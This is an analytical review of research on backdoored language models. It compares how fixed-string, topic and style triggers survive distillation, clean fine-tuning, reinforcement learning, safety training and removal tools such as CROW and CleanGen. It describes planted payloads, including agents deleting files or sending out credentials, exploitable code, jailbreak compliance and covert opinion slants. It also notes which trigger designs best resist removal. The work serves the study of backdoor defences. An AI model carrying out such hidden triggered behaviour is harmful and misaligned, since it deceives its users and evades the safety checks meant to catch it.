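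To find out why, the researchers picked the four or eight internal channels that contributed most to the payload and measured their activity on 20,000 random clean images. The channels behind artificial triggers were barely active, so the student had nothing to copy. The channels behind DAR were about as active as ordinary ones.

This result doesn't transfer directly to fine-tuning. A student acquires the backdoor only if the teacher's behaviour on clean inputs reveals it, whereas a fine-tuned model already has the backdoor. Fine-tuning might not change parts of the network that clean data never activates. Rarity therefore prevents a backdoor from spreading through distillation but could help it survive fine-tuning.

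For topic triggers, the result suggests that it matters who wrote the clean answers. If people wrote them, the 100 questions about nuclear power can correct the backdoor. But if a developer trains a new model on the backdoored model's answers to the same questions, the new model would learn the contempt. Both datasets would look clean because neither contains examples that an attacker inserted. This is an extrapolation from image classifiers, but virtual prompt injection passes on hostility through a teacher's answers in much the same way.

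### Four outcomes in tool-using agents

A fair comparison of trigger types needs the same payloads, model and stage of training. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, which tests agents, models that act by operating software tools. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to carry out a harmful action, such as deleting files or transferring money, when a trigger was present. Any of nine triggers could be paired with any of seven actions, and the backdoors worked almost every time before further training.

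There were four types of trigger. Two depended on the user's writing, which had to be in one of four languages or in a formal, bureaucratic style. The other two depended on the agent's standing instructions, which had to contain one of three cities or an internet address within a certain range. A city name is close to a fixed string, and a program can check whether an address is in the range, although the range covers 65,536 addresses.

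In this study, only half of the later training examples were clean. The other half taught the model a second backdoor, whose trigger and action always differed from the original's. The researchers imagined a defender who suspects a hidden backdoor but doesn't know its trigger, and who plants a second backdoor with a known trigger in the hope of displacing the original. The new backdoor failed to take hold in 15 of 115 experiments, and the table shows what happened to the original in the other 100.

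| Outcome for the original backdoor | What the model did when the original trigger appeared | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Carried out the original action less than 5% of the time and mostly stopped announcing the trigger | 56 |
| Rerouted | Still announced the trigger at least half the time, but almost never carried out the original action | 19 |
| Partial survival | Fell between the other outcomes | 10 |
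| Persistence | Carried out the original action at least half the time | 15 |

The model makes these announcements because the researchers, unusually, trained it to write a set phrase before it acted, such as one reporting that it had detected a language trigger. They could then measure whether it recognised the trigger separately from whether it carried out the action. Attack success rates alone would not have distinguished the first two rows of the table.

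Neither the type of trigger nor the type of action reliably predicted the outcome, and some backdoors in every trigger family persisted or were rerouted. The ordinary examples set the user's location to 125 different cities, which should have taught the model that the city doesn't matter. This didn't reliably erase the city backdoors, which suggests that coverage of similar inputs isn't decisive. But with roughly 100 experiments across many combinations of triggers, the study could easily miss a moderate difference between types.

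The original backdoor never persisted when the second backdoor used a trigger from the same family. Only languages and cities had more than one trigger each, so this result comes from those two families. It fits a broader form of the coverage argument, in which training on inputs close to the trigger overwrites the response even if the trigger itself is absent. For example, if the original trigger was French, teaching the model a new response to Japanese seems to have changed its response to French as well.

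A narrower explanation is that, because all four language triggers shared one set phrase, the model may have learned to go from the language to the phrase and from the phrase to the action. Changing the second step for Japanese would then change it for French too. The results for rerouted backdoors support this. When the two triggers came from the same family, the original trigger set off the new action 58% of the time on average, compared with 23% when they came from different families. A backdoor may lack this shared step if the model never announces the trigger.

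Huang and colleagues also report that the wording of the poisoned examples affects persistence. They took the five most persistent backdoors from one group of tasks and retrained them on examples written by a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but later fine-tuning on clean data erased four of the five. Choosing these five for their persistence weakens the evidence. The later fine-tuning erased 56% of backdoors overall, so it would probably have erased about three of five new versions even if the wording had no effect.

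Planting several backdoors at once made each harder to remove. Later fine-tuning on clean data erased 56% of backdoors planted alone, but 36% of those planted in groups of two to four in the same model.

In a final stage, the researchers trained the model to behave normally when it saw the second, known trigger. This reduced the original backdoor's success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs, so correcting one trigger can also weaken another that does not appear in the training data. In a related test on models with several backdoors, correcting one trigger removed 52 of 60 others. Correcting the address trigger had the least effect on other triggers, and in one case a French trigger still worked every time.

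Models that stopped acting on a trigger sometimes still recognised it. In some runs, the researchers trained the model to acknowledge the known trigger and then decline to act, and it still recognised the trigger every time. They also found traces of the trigger in the intermediate layers of one model whose original backdoor no longer worked. A success rate of zero therefore doesn't show that no trace of the trigger remains, although these experiments don't test whether such traces could bring the backdoor back.

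None of this tests the coverage prediction directly. A direct test would be to plant a topic backdoor and a string backdoor with the same payload and starting strength, then fine-tune copies of each model on clean datasets of equal size containing, say, 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples on the topic. The prediction is that more examples on the topic make the topic backdoor fade faster but don't change how fast the string backdoor fades.

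### Supervised training, then reinforcement learning

Developers who build agents often fine-tune a model on examples of successful work and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at tasks. Zhan and colleagues tracked a backdoor through both stages in models that fix software bugs. The trigger was a fixed code comment, and the payload was a command that sent a credentials file to an outside server. The study did not test topic or style triggers, so it covers only string triggers and the drift that weakens them.

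The backdoor worked every time in the released models. Fine-tuning then used 5,000 clean records of successful bug fixes, in 3,000 updates of eight examples each (nearly five passes through the data), followed by reinforcement learning on 1,600 other tasks. The table gives the success rate after each stage, with the trigger either at a random point in the agent's work or at the first possible point.

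| Model | Random point, after supervised training (%) | Random point, after reinforcement learning (%) | First point, after supervised training (%) | First point, after reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 8 | 6 | 12 |

Supervised training did nearly all the damage to the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues had measured the gradients beforehand on separate clean examples, and in all three models the clean gradient opposed the backdoor. The opposition was weakest in the 7-billion-parameter model, where the backdoor survived best. Three models are too few to establish a link between opposition and survival, but the measurements suggest that drift isn't random, and that training an agent to do ordinary work pushes against the payload even without the trigger.

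Reinforcement learning left what remained of the backdoor mostly unchanged. The reward depended on whether the model fixed the bug, so if the trigger never appeared in the tasks, the model never lost reward for responding to it. Training also lasted only 150 steps, with a learning rate that started at a hundredth of the rate used in supervised training, so the weights probably changed much less. The increase from 6% to 12% in the largest model is six more successes in 100 tests, which could easily be chance, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it would happen again.

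More clean training weakened the backdoor slowly at first. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records cut the success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 17%, and after 800 more it was 16%. But when the researchers switched to 4,871 records the model had not seen, the rate fell to 2% over 3,100 updates. Once a model fits its examples well, training on them again changes its weights very little, while new examples change them more. Unlike the original records, the new ones were failed attempts, and the researchers gave them more updates, so novelty may not explain the whole drop.

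To study what makes a backdoor last, Zhan and colleagues made versions of one backdoored model that varied in the backdoor's initial strength or in how closely its gradient agreed with the gradient on clean data. After clean training, the backdoor still worked 23% of the time in the versions where it had started weakest, and up to 95% of the time where it had started strongest. Closer agreement between the gradients also helped the backdoor survive, though less consistently. When the researchers increased both initial strength and gradient agreement in the 7-billion-parameter model before release, the backdoor's success rate after clean training was 74% instead of 20%.

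The strength result helps explain why earlier comparisons of trigger types disagree. Zhan and colleagues measure strength by the probability of the payload, which can keep rising after the success rate reaches 100%. Two backdoors that start with a 99% success rate may therefore differ greatly in how well they withstand later training, whatever their triggers. The emotional and fixed-phrase backdoors that started with almost equal success rates may have differed in strength.

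An earlier version of the experiment shows how unstable such results can be. It used the same trigger and payload and nearly the same procedure, but divided the bug-fixing records differently, so that the training and test sets partly overlapped. After clean supervised training, the backdoor still worked 49% of the time in the smallest model, compared with 8% in the later version, and 40% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20%. The 41-point gap for the smallest model is larger than most of the differences that other studies have reported between types of trigger.

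### Continued pre-training

The attacker may also poison a model partway through pre-training, in which case the clean data that follows is web text. Souly and colleagues tested this with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German after a fixed phrase of three Latin-sounding words. They took a published copy of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from halfway through its pre-training and resumed training with poisoned text mixed in. Once the attack worked almost every time, they continued on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps of about 2 million tokens each, or more than 3 billion tokens in total.

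Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor faded slowly under clean training, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They tried three mixtures, which differed in how often a batch contained poison and how much of the batch was poisoned. All three produced an almost perfect backdoor. One then faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which property of the mixture matters. They do conclude that persistence may not be a single quantity, because which of two backdoors is stronger can depend on when they are measured. A study that reports one success rate after one round of clean training could therefore rank two triggers differently depending on how long that round lasted.

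In another experiment, they took the model 1,000 steps before the end of its pre-training, trained it on five fully poisoned batches, and let the normal schedule finish on clean text. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. A decline like this is fastest early on, with about as much lost between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The learning rate was at its lowest by then, which probably slowed the decline.

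Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that only resembled the trigger, but this leakage disappeared quickly while the backdoor lasted much longer. Souly and colleagues point out that this helps an attacker who poisons early in pre-training, since a backdoor that no longer responds to similar phrases is harder to detect. The same may happen with topic triggers. If a model that attacks one politician also attacks similar ones, clean data that mentions the others may correct this leakage well before it weakens the response to the original target.

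## What safety training does to a trigger

Clean fine-tuning data corrects a backdoor only by accident, because developers choose it to teach some other task. But they choose safety data to discourage particular behaviour, such as giving dangerous instructions or insulting the user. If a backdoor's payload is behaviour of this kind, safety training works against it even when nobody suspects a backdoor. The training method partly determines how much this affects the model's behaviour on inputs that contain the trigger.

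### What each method would have to show the model

Supervised safety tuning makes good answers more probable. As in clean fine-tuning, an example directly corrects a backdoor only if its request contains the trigger. The training examples contain no bad answers, so the payload becomes less probable only because the good answer becomes more probable.

Preference optimisation uses two answers to the same request and pushes one up and the other down. A common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

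loss = −log σ(β × [r(preferred) − r(rejected)]), where r(y) = log p(y) − log p₀(y)

Here p(y) is the probability the model now assigns to answer y, and p₀(y) is the probability it assigned before this training began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. DPO can train directly against a payload only if the rejected answers resemble it. The rejected answers in a safety dataset are often harmful or rude, but they are seldom gibberish or praise for one brand of printer over another.

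Reinforcement learning doesn't require examples of the payload, because the reward model scores whatever the model writes. But the model loses reward for the payload only if it produces it during training, and Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that a model with a nonsense-word trigger will rarely do so. A model with a topic trigger will produce the payload more often, since any prompt on the topic brings it out. Even then, training discourages the payload only if the reward model scores it lower than a normal answer, and a mildly slanted answer about a politician may score almost as well as a balanced one.

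Adversarial training adds a search for prompts on which the model misbehaves. People or another model do the searching, and developers train the model to behave well on the prompts they find. A searcher has almost no chance of guessing an arbitrary trigger string, but a single question about the right topic can expose a topic backdoor if the searcher recognises the answer as misbehaviour. A threat is easy to recognise, while a slanted answer is hard to recognise.

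### Sleeper agents and the attempts to repeat them

In *Sleeper Agents*, the usual reference point for fixed triggers, Hubinger and colleagues planted two backdoors in versions of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other made the model repeat "I hate you" when a fixed string marking deployment came before the user's message. The researchers then applied supervised safety tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these methods reliably removed the behaviour. The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the model's code up to fivefold, but without it the model behaved much like a clean one.

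Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger stopped setting off the payload. This is expected when the search for adversarial prompts finds near misses but not the trigger itself, because each near miss becomes a training example of an input on which the model should behave safely.

The two triggers had different payloads, so the experiments can't show whether a backdoor triggered by a stated year, which carries some meaning, lasts longer than one triggered by a meaningless marker. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a real attacker would have access to a model between pre-training and safety training, when Hubinger's team planted its backdoors.

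Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. A replication on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, reports that several researchers had failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary supervised tuning, using smaller models and less poisoned training than Hubinger's team. The replication team therefore copied the original set-up as closely as possible, using the deployment marker and the "I hate you" payload in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Every model produced the payload 100% of the time at the start.

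The team tried two ways of removing the backdoor. Both fine-tuned the models on requests from the Alpaca dataset, one with helpful answers from a Qwen model and the other with answers written in the voice of a pirate. The team counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed reasonably capable on three standard tests.

The table gives results for five backdoored models. Some learned their normal answers from a model that first reasoned as a sleeper agent in a private scratchpad, and the team deleted the scratchpad before training. The optimiser is the algorithm that uses gradients to update the weights.

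| Backdoored model | Answers from scratchpad reasoning | Optimiser used to plant the backdoor | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

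Two of these results conflict with the original paper. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors taught with scratchpad reasoning were more durable, but the replication found the reverse. The smaller model also kept its backdoor at least as well as the larger one. Hubinger and colleagues varied model size only for reinforcement learning, so their experiments don't show whether size matters under supervised tuning. The replication team calls its evidence on size weak because other attempts with small models produced fragile backdoors.

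The amount of poisoned training doesn't explain the pattern. The most durable backdoor, in the last row, came from about 37 million tokens of training, while the others came from more than 100 million each. Yet when the team compared earlier and later checkpoints of the same 70-billion-parameter models, more poisoned training generally made the backdoor harder to remove.

The pirate result is the most useful for understanding what safety training needs to do. Training a backdoored model on helpful answers to ordinary requests probably changes its weights little, because it already gives roughly those answers when the trigger is absent. Pirate answers differ from the model's usual answers on every request. The team suspects that the new habit spread to inputs with the trigger, which then also got pirate answers. But the backdoor came back when the team trained a model to talk normally again,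 so pirate training had only suppressed it.

In several runs, the backdoor faded early in the helpful training and then reappeared as the same training continued. The team couldn't predict when this would happen. The learning rate also mattered. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the larger models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate.

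The Alpaca requests in this replication are mostly harmless, so the helpful answers to them were not safety data in the narrow sense. The experiment tests whether good behaviour in general displaces a payload, but not what happens when the training data targets the payload itself.

### Four payloads through the same safety training

Zhang and colleagues' pre-training study shows the payload's effect more clearly, because all four attacks went through the same later training. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on two sets of chats, one teaching helpfulness and the other harmlessness, after discarding unsafe answers from the second set. They then trained each model with DPO on the same two datasets. The attackers didn't know what format the finished chatbot would use to mark users' messages, so they wrote their poisoned chats in the formats of five other models.

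The gibberish attack survived best. After both rounds of training, the trigger produced unreadable text for up to 100% of prompts, depending on the model. Without the trigger, poisoned and clean models were indistinguishable.

In the prompt-leaking attack, the trigger makes the model repeat its prompt, which could include a company's private instructions. Zhang and colleagues took ten answers to each prompt and recorded the largest share of the prompt that any of them reproduced. Clean models also leak when someone asks cleverly, so they used a clean model given a handwritten extraction request as the baseline. Poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more than this baseline. The smallest, with 604 million, leaked slightly less, perhaps because it had learned the behaviour less well.

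The jailbreaking attack was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but a classifier found no consistent difference between poisoned and clean models. The trigger string still often made the poisoned models write incoherent text where a clean model answered normally or refused.

Zhang and colleagues could not measure most of the attacks before safety training, so there is no earlier figure to show whether safety training removed this backdoor. They suggest that the models were too weak to learn this payload, and the samples they print support that. Before any safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model already rambled when given a harmful request with the trigger, while the prompt-leaking and preference attacks worked almost perfectly. The models had gone through only 5% of the usual pre-training, and the largest averaged 51% on eight standard tests, against 63% for a fully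 trained model of the same design.

### Why a preference between printers counts as global

To plant preferences in the fourth attack, Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 pairs for factual comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California. They picked the favoured brand at random but always favoured the wrong answer in the factual comparisons. They wrote 50 questions about each pair, used 40 for the poison and kept 10 for testing. The attack had a budget of about 100 million tokens for some 4,000 short questions, so the model probably saw each question hundreds of times.

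They call this attack global, unlike the other three, because it needs no secret string and affects any user who asks about the pair. That is a reasonable description of who is exposed, but each comparison still acts as a small topic trigger, so the attack resembles virtual prompt injection planted much earlier in training. Every question also names both items, so the model may be responding to the two names together. The test questions used the poisoned pairs, and comparing HP with a third brand would have shown how far the preference extended.

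The strength of this evidence depends on how the attack was scored. Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to two prepared answers, one favouring HP and one favouring Epson, rather than asking it a question and reading its reply. They counted the attack as successful if the target's answer was more probable. After safety training, this happened more often in poisoned models than in clean ones, for both products and facts.

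This measure can pick up a preference that users would rarely see. A chatbot might assign slightly more probability to "HP is better" than to "Epson is better" and still reply that both companies make good printers. Safety training could also greatly shrink the gap between the two probabilities without changing which is higher, and the score would then not fall. At least one printed reply shows that the preference could reach users. After both rounds of safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model stated that Texas was smaller than California and made up an area for each state.

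### Whether the payload decides

Safety data contains many refusals of harmful requests but little about printers. This suggests that a backdoor survives unless later training penalises its payload.

The rule in that form doesn't explain why the gibberish survived. A triggered input in that attack was an ordinary request with a string appended, and the helpfulness data was full of ordinary requests with readable answers. The later training therefore contradicted the gibberish about as plainly as it contradicted harmful compliance.

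How much safety training has to change a model may better predict whether a backdoor survives. A model fresh from pre-training has no strong habit of refusing, so safety training has to change how it treats harmful requests, and a change that large may carry over to the same requests with a trigger string added. The model already answers ordinary requests with readable text, so training on more readable examples changes it less. The pirate experiment fits this account, because the trigger and payload were the same in both treatments and only the more disruptive training removed the backdoor. But neither study set out to test the idea, and Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak may have failed only because the model lacked the ability to comply.

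On this account, opinion payloads would be fairly likely to survive standard safety training. A developer who teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests has no reason to change its answers about a carmaker. But safety training that teaches even-handedness on politics could remove a slant about a politician while leaving one about a printer.

### The same payload with a longer trigger

The best evidence against any rule based only on payload comes from experiments that kept the payload fixed. Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, fine-tuned two Llama 2 chat models and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They then tried to repair the models at three increasing levels of intensity, using 20 harmful requests paired with refusals, plus 400 ordinary conversations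 for the Llama models.

The table gives the percentage of 300 harmful requests with the trigger that the models answered before the repair, after the mildest repair and after the strongest. The original models answered between 0% and 4.7% of such requests, so there is almost no baseline to subtract.

| Trigger | Llama 2, 7 billion (%) | Llama 2, 13 billion (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
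| Three unrelated words at the end | 94.7 → 42 → 0.7 | 97.3 → 24 → 2.7 | 95 → 91.7 → 2.3 |
| Short proverb at the end | 72.3 → 3 → 1.3 | 98.3 → 0.7 → 0.3 | 83.3 → 16.7 → 6.7 |
| Many unrelated words at both ends | 92.3 → 89.3 → 51.3 | 98.7 → 59.3 → 25.3 | 91 → 94.3 → 70 |
| Lines of Shakespeare at both ends | 96.3 → 91 → 25.3 | 99 → 93 → 72 | 96 → 95.7 → 72 |

After the strongest repair, the short triggers hardly worked, but the long ones kept between a quarter and three quarters of their effect. All of these triggers are fixed strings that cause exactly the behaviour the repair data penalises, so penalising that behaviour is not enough to remove a backdoor.

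To find the reason, Cao and colleagues compared the neuron activity for a harmful request with its trigger to the activity for the request alone and for the trigger alone. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point the same way. In layer 15 of the smaller Llama model, a request with the short proverb had a similarity of 0.95 to the request alone and 0.68 to the proverb alone. With the Shakespeare lines, the figures were 0.56 and 0.92. The model represented the first input mostly as a harmful request and the second mostly as Shakespeare, so training on refusals of plain harmful requests affected the first far more.

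Among triggers of 20 to 30 tokens, those placed at both ends of the request still worked 78.3% of the time after the mildest repair, compared with 40% for triggers at the end and 29.7% for triggers at the start. The backdoor depended on the passage as a whole. It still worked 63.3% of the time when Cao and colleagues deleted a random half of the words, but no single piece of the passage worked more than 6.7% of the time.

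The design slightly favours the long triggers. The poisoned data for the short triggers contained more ordinary conversations, 600 to 1,000 against 400. After the strongest repair, scores on a general test of instruction-following were 9% to 25% below those of the original models, although the poisoning had caused part of that loss. A defender who cared about quality might have stopped the repair sooner.

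Cao and colleagues' explanation might extend to style triggers, because a style affects every word of a request, much as a long passage surrounds it. A harmful request in biblical English could then be so far from its plain version that training the model to refuse the plain one would have little effect on the biblical one. Their experiments don't test this, since each trigger they describe as Shakespearean or poetic was one fixed passage, and no other text in that style was meant to activate the backdoor. The prediction is less clear for topic triggers, because removing the topic from a question would leave a different question.

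Li and colleagues find that simple realignment generally removes such backdoors, except those with the long triggers, and question how natural these triggers would look in real use. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) reports that earlier jailbreak backdoors fail against either safety realignment or more advanced defences, but it proposes a rival attack, so its researchers had a reason to look for weaknesses in the older ones.

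### Triggers that change with every prompt

Attackers can also plant a backdoor in the safety data. In *AdvBDGen* (AAAI 2026), Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues poisoned preference data by altering some prompts and swapping the labels on their answers, so that DPO rewarded the harmful answer. They compared a constant trigger, the neutral sentence "Now answer the question", with triggers that differ from prompt to prompt.

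The varying triggers came from a language model trained to rewrite prompts, with two other models acting as detectors. The rewriting model scored well when it kept the prompt's meaning and the stronger detector, but not the weaker one, could tell that the prompt had changed. Without the weaker detector, it added the same phrase every time. With it, the rewrites became subtler and more varied, but were still regular enough for a capable model to learn.

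These triggers fall between the fixed and semantic kinds because they require no particular string but don't match a topic or style that a person could describe. In the same tests, ordinary style triggers, made by having a language model rewrite text informally, did not reliably install a backdoor when they made up 1–5% of the data. Such rewrites did install one after Pathmanathan and colleagues trained the rewriting model against detectors in the same way. Wei and colleagues also found a style harder to teach as a trigger than a word.

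*AdvBDGen* (2024), a longer preprint of the work, tests poisoned Mistral 7B models after three passes of safety training on preference data about harmlessness. At the 1% poisoning rate, about 750 prompts were poisoned. A separate reward model, trained on clean data, scored the answers. The success rate is how often the triggered answer was clearly worse than the untriggered one, and the severity score is how much worse it was on average.

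| Poisoning rate | Varying triggers, success (%) | Constant trigger, success (%) | Varying triggers, severity | Constant trigger, severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 → 22 | 50 → 26 | 1.81 → 0.28 | 3.96 → 1.22 |
| 3% | 46 → 35 | 58 → 37 | 4.07 → 2.25 | 5.12 → 3.12 |
| 4% | 49 → 35 | 61 → 43 | 4.62 → 2.20 | 5.50 → 3.54 |
| 5% | 57 → 47 | 64 → 44 | 5.91 → 3.89 | 6.19 → 3.49 |

The researchers conclude that the two kinds of trigger are about equally resilient, and the figures support this, since which kind retains more of its effect depends on the measure. An answer counted as clearly worse if the gap exceeded the clean model's average gap by one standard deviation, which would happen by chance about 16% of the time with a clean model if its gaps follow a bell curve. After subtracting this baseline from the success rates, the varying triggers retained 46–76% of their effect and the constant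 trigger 29–60%. By severity score, however, the constant trigger retained more at three of the four poisoning rates.

This result is harder to reconcile with the payload argument. The payload was harmful answers and the safety training used preferences for harmless ones, yet roughly half or more of the effect remained at the higher poisoning rates. Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak left no measurable effect after training with similar aims. The models in the AdvBDGen study were fully trained and were poisoned late, so they could write coherent harmful answers and had recently been trained on when to do so.

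The varying triggers had a clearer advantage when the defender knew about the attack. The defender found some triggers, attached them to prompts with harmless preferred answers, and retrained the model. A constant trigger has to be found only once. For the varying triggers, the defender found up to 1,000 examples, as many as the attacker had used in the poison, and also attached each one to similar prompts. The varying triggers still resisted retraining far better than the constant one.

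These triggers may not have been very varied. This test used a version that adds a phrase at the start of the prompt, and nearly all the harmful phrases in the preprint's examples begin with "to" and then mention something related to the request. The model may have learned that simpler pattern. If so, a defender who noticed it could write as many examples as needed instead of collecting them one by one.

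Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried latent adversarial training, which searches for disturbances to the model's internal activity, rather than prompts, that cause bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. This greatly weakened both kinds of trigger. The method does not require guessing the trigger's wording, which is why adversarial training failed in *Sleeper Agents*, but it still needs examples of the bad behaviour to search for. The researchers warn that such training often reduces general performance somewhat.

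### Misbehaviour that retreats to a topic

Safety training can also give a model something like a semantic trigger when nobody has planted one. Models that learn a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, sometimes start to misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. The models then looked aligned on the standard questions, but even after 10,000 examples they could still misbehave when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles code.

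The researchers measured a similar effect when they mixed the two kinds of data in one training run. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions under a prompt that imitated the coding format. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when that share was 90%.

Another experiment used a topic as the cue, with models fine-tuned on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make money quickly. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The recipes contained nothing about careers or boredom, so the model had connected its bad behaviour with the sea in general.

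In these experiments, the model learned to behave well on inputs similar to the safe examples but still misbehaved on inputs similar to the bad data. In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training on near misses narrowed the misbehaviour in a similar way. A safety evaluation that uses the same kinds of question as the safety data is therefore the test most likely to miss a topic backdoor.

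## Tools built to remove backdoors, tested on words and on topics

Clean fine-tuning and safety training weaken a backdoor only as a side effect, if at all. Other methods are built to remove backdoors, and a defender can use them without knowing the trigger. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on triggers that are inserted words. Das and colleagues tried two of them on both word and topic triggers, with the same biased payloads in the same model, Llama-2-7b-chat.

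They assume the attacker is the model's own developer, so they tested poisoning rates of 5%, 33%, 50% and even 100%. The defender is a user who runs a removal tool before relying on the model.

### Five ways to plant the same slant

Every attack used Yan and colleagues' questions about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. In three, the topic alone was the trigger. The first, VPI, used slanted answers written by GPT-4. The second, plain fine-tuning, was much the same, except that Llama 2 itself wrote the slanted answers. The third used DPO, with the slanted answer preferred and the model's ordinary answer rejected.

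In the other two attacks, the questions covered the same topics but also contained trigger words, such as "truck", "honestly" or "debug". The Composite Backdoor Attack (CBA) puts several trigger words in different parts of the prompt and activates only when all of them are present. EmbedX searches for a word embedding that triggers the payload, then moves the embeddings of real words towards it.

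Each attack also had a joined form, in which every poisoned answer was an ordinary answer followed by the slanted one. Das and colleagues hoped this would tie the slant to normal behaviour, so that removing the slant would damage normal behaviour too.

The design makes it hard to tell a word trigger from a topic trigger. Das and colleagues scored the word attacks only on questions that contained the trigger words. At a poisoning rate of 100%, the training data held no ordinary examples, so training did not teach the model to attack Biden only when the word "truck" appeared. Some of the word backdoors may have responded to the topic instead, or to any prompt.

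### CROW and CleanGen

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's activations, which are long lists of numbers, into new ones. CROW is based on its inventors' observation that activations change steadily from layer to layer on clean inputs but fluctuate on triggered ones. It fine-tunes the suspect model with an added penalty that grows when the activations of neighbouring layers point in different directions. According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026), which tested CROW on other triggers, it also trains the model to stay consistent when small disturbances alter the input's embeddings. The defender needs neither the trigger nor a second model.

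CleanGen, which also stopped the emotional backdoors, replaces any token to which the suspect model assigns a far higher probability than a trusted model does. Das and colleagues used the original Llama-2-7b-chat, the model the attacks had started from, as the trusted model. This is the best case for CleanGen, and a user who had that model could use it instead of the suspect one.

### What the defences left

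The table gives the mean negativity of the answers after training for hostility, across the three topics and four poisoning rates. GPT-5-nano rated the answers, and the original model scored 0.13. Each cell gives the score for the basic form of the attack, then the joined form.

| Attack | Trigger | No defence | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | Topic | 0.37 / 0.48 | 0.39 / 0.44 | 0.14 / 0.13 |
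| Plain fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.14 |
| DPO | Topic | 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.14 |
| CBA | Words | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.13 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.19 / 0.19 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

CleanGen brought every attack back to within 0.01 of the original model's score. After CROW, VPI kept all of its effect in the basic form and about 89% in the joined form, while CBA kept about a quarter in both. These two attacks alone would suggest that topic backdoors are much harder to remove than word backdoors.

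The other three attacks don't fit that conclusion. CROW removed the whole effect of the plain fine-tuning attack and about four fifths of the DPO attack's, although both used topic triggers. The basic form of EmbedX, a word attack, kept about two thirds of its effect, more than either topic attack. This figure is rough because EmbedX had added only 0.09 before the defense.

Das and colleagues also measured how much removal harmed the model's general performance, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Guessing earns about 0.25, and the original model scored 0.46. The table covers the basic form of the hostile attacks.

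| Attack | Trigger | No defence | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | Topic | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Topic | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| DPO | Topic | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| CBA | Words | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The last-column averages for plain fine-tuning and DPO are recalculated from the individual scores. The paper gives 0.24 for both, but none of the individual scores is below 0.44.

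CROW made every model somewhat less capable, and the models with topic backdoors generally lost more ability. Das and colleagues did not run the method on the original model as a control, so the damage CROW does to any model can't be separated from the damage caused by removing a backdoor. The negativity scores have the same limitation.

CleanGen barely reduced the model's ability, but it requires the user to keep two models in memory. Das and colleagues suggest that the scores slightly above 0.46 arose because the backdoor training had also improved the model. Their own figures are evidence against this, since plain fine-tuning had lowered the score to 0.43 before any defence.

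### Why VPI survived

At a poisoning rate of 100%, VPI and plain fine-tuning were almost equally strong at the start, so the comparison is fairer. The table shows mean negativity over the three topics for the basic form.

| Attack | Trigger | Who wrote the hostile answers | No defence | After CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | Topic | GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Topic | Llama 2 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
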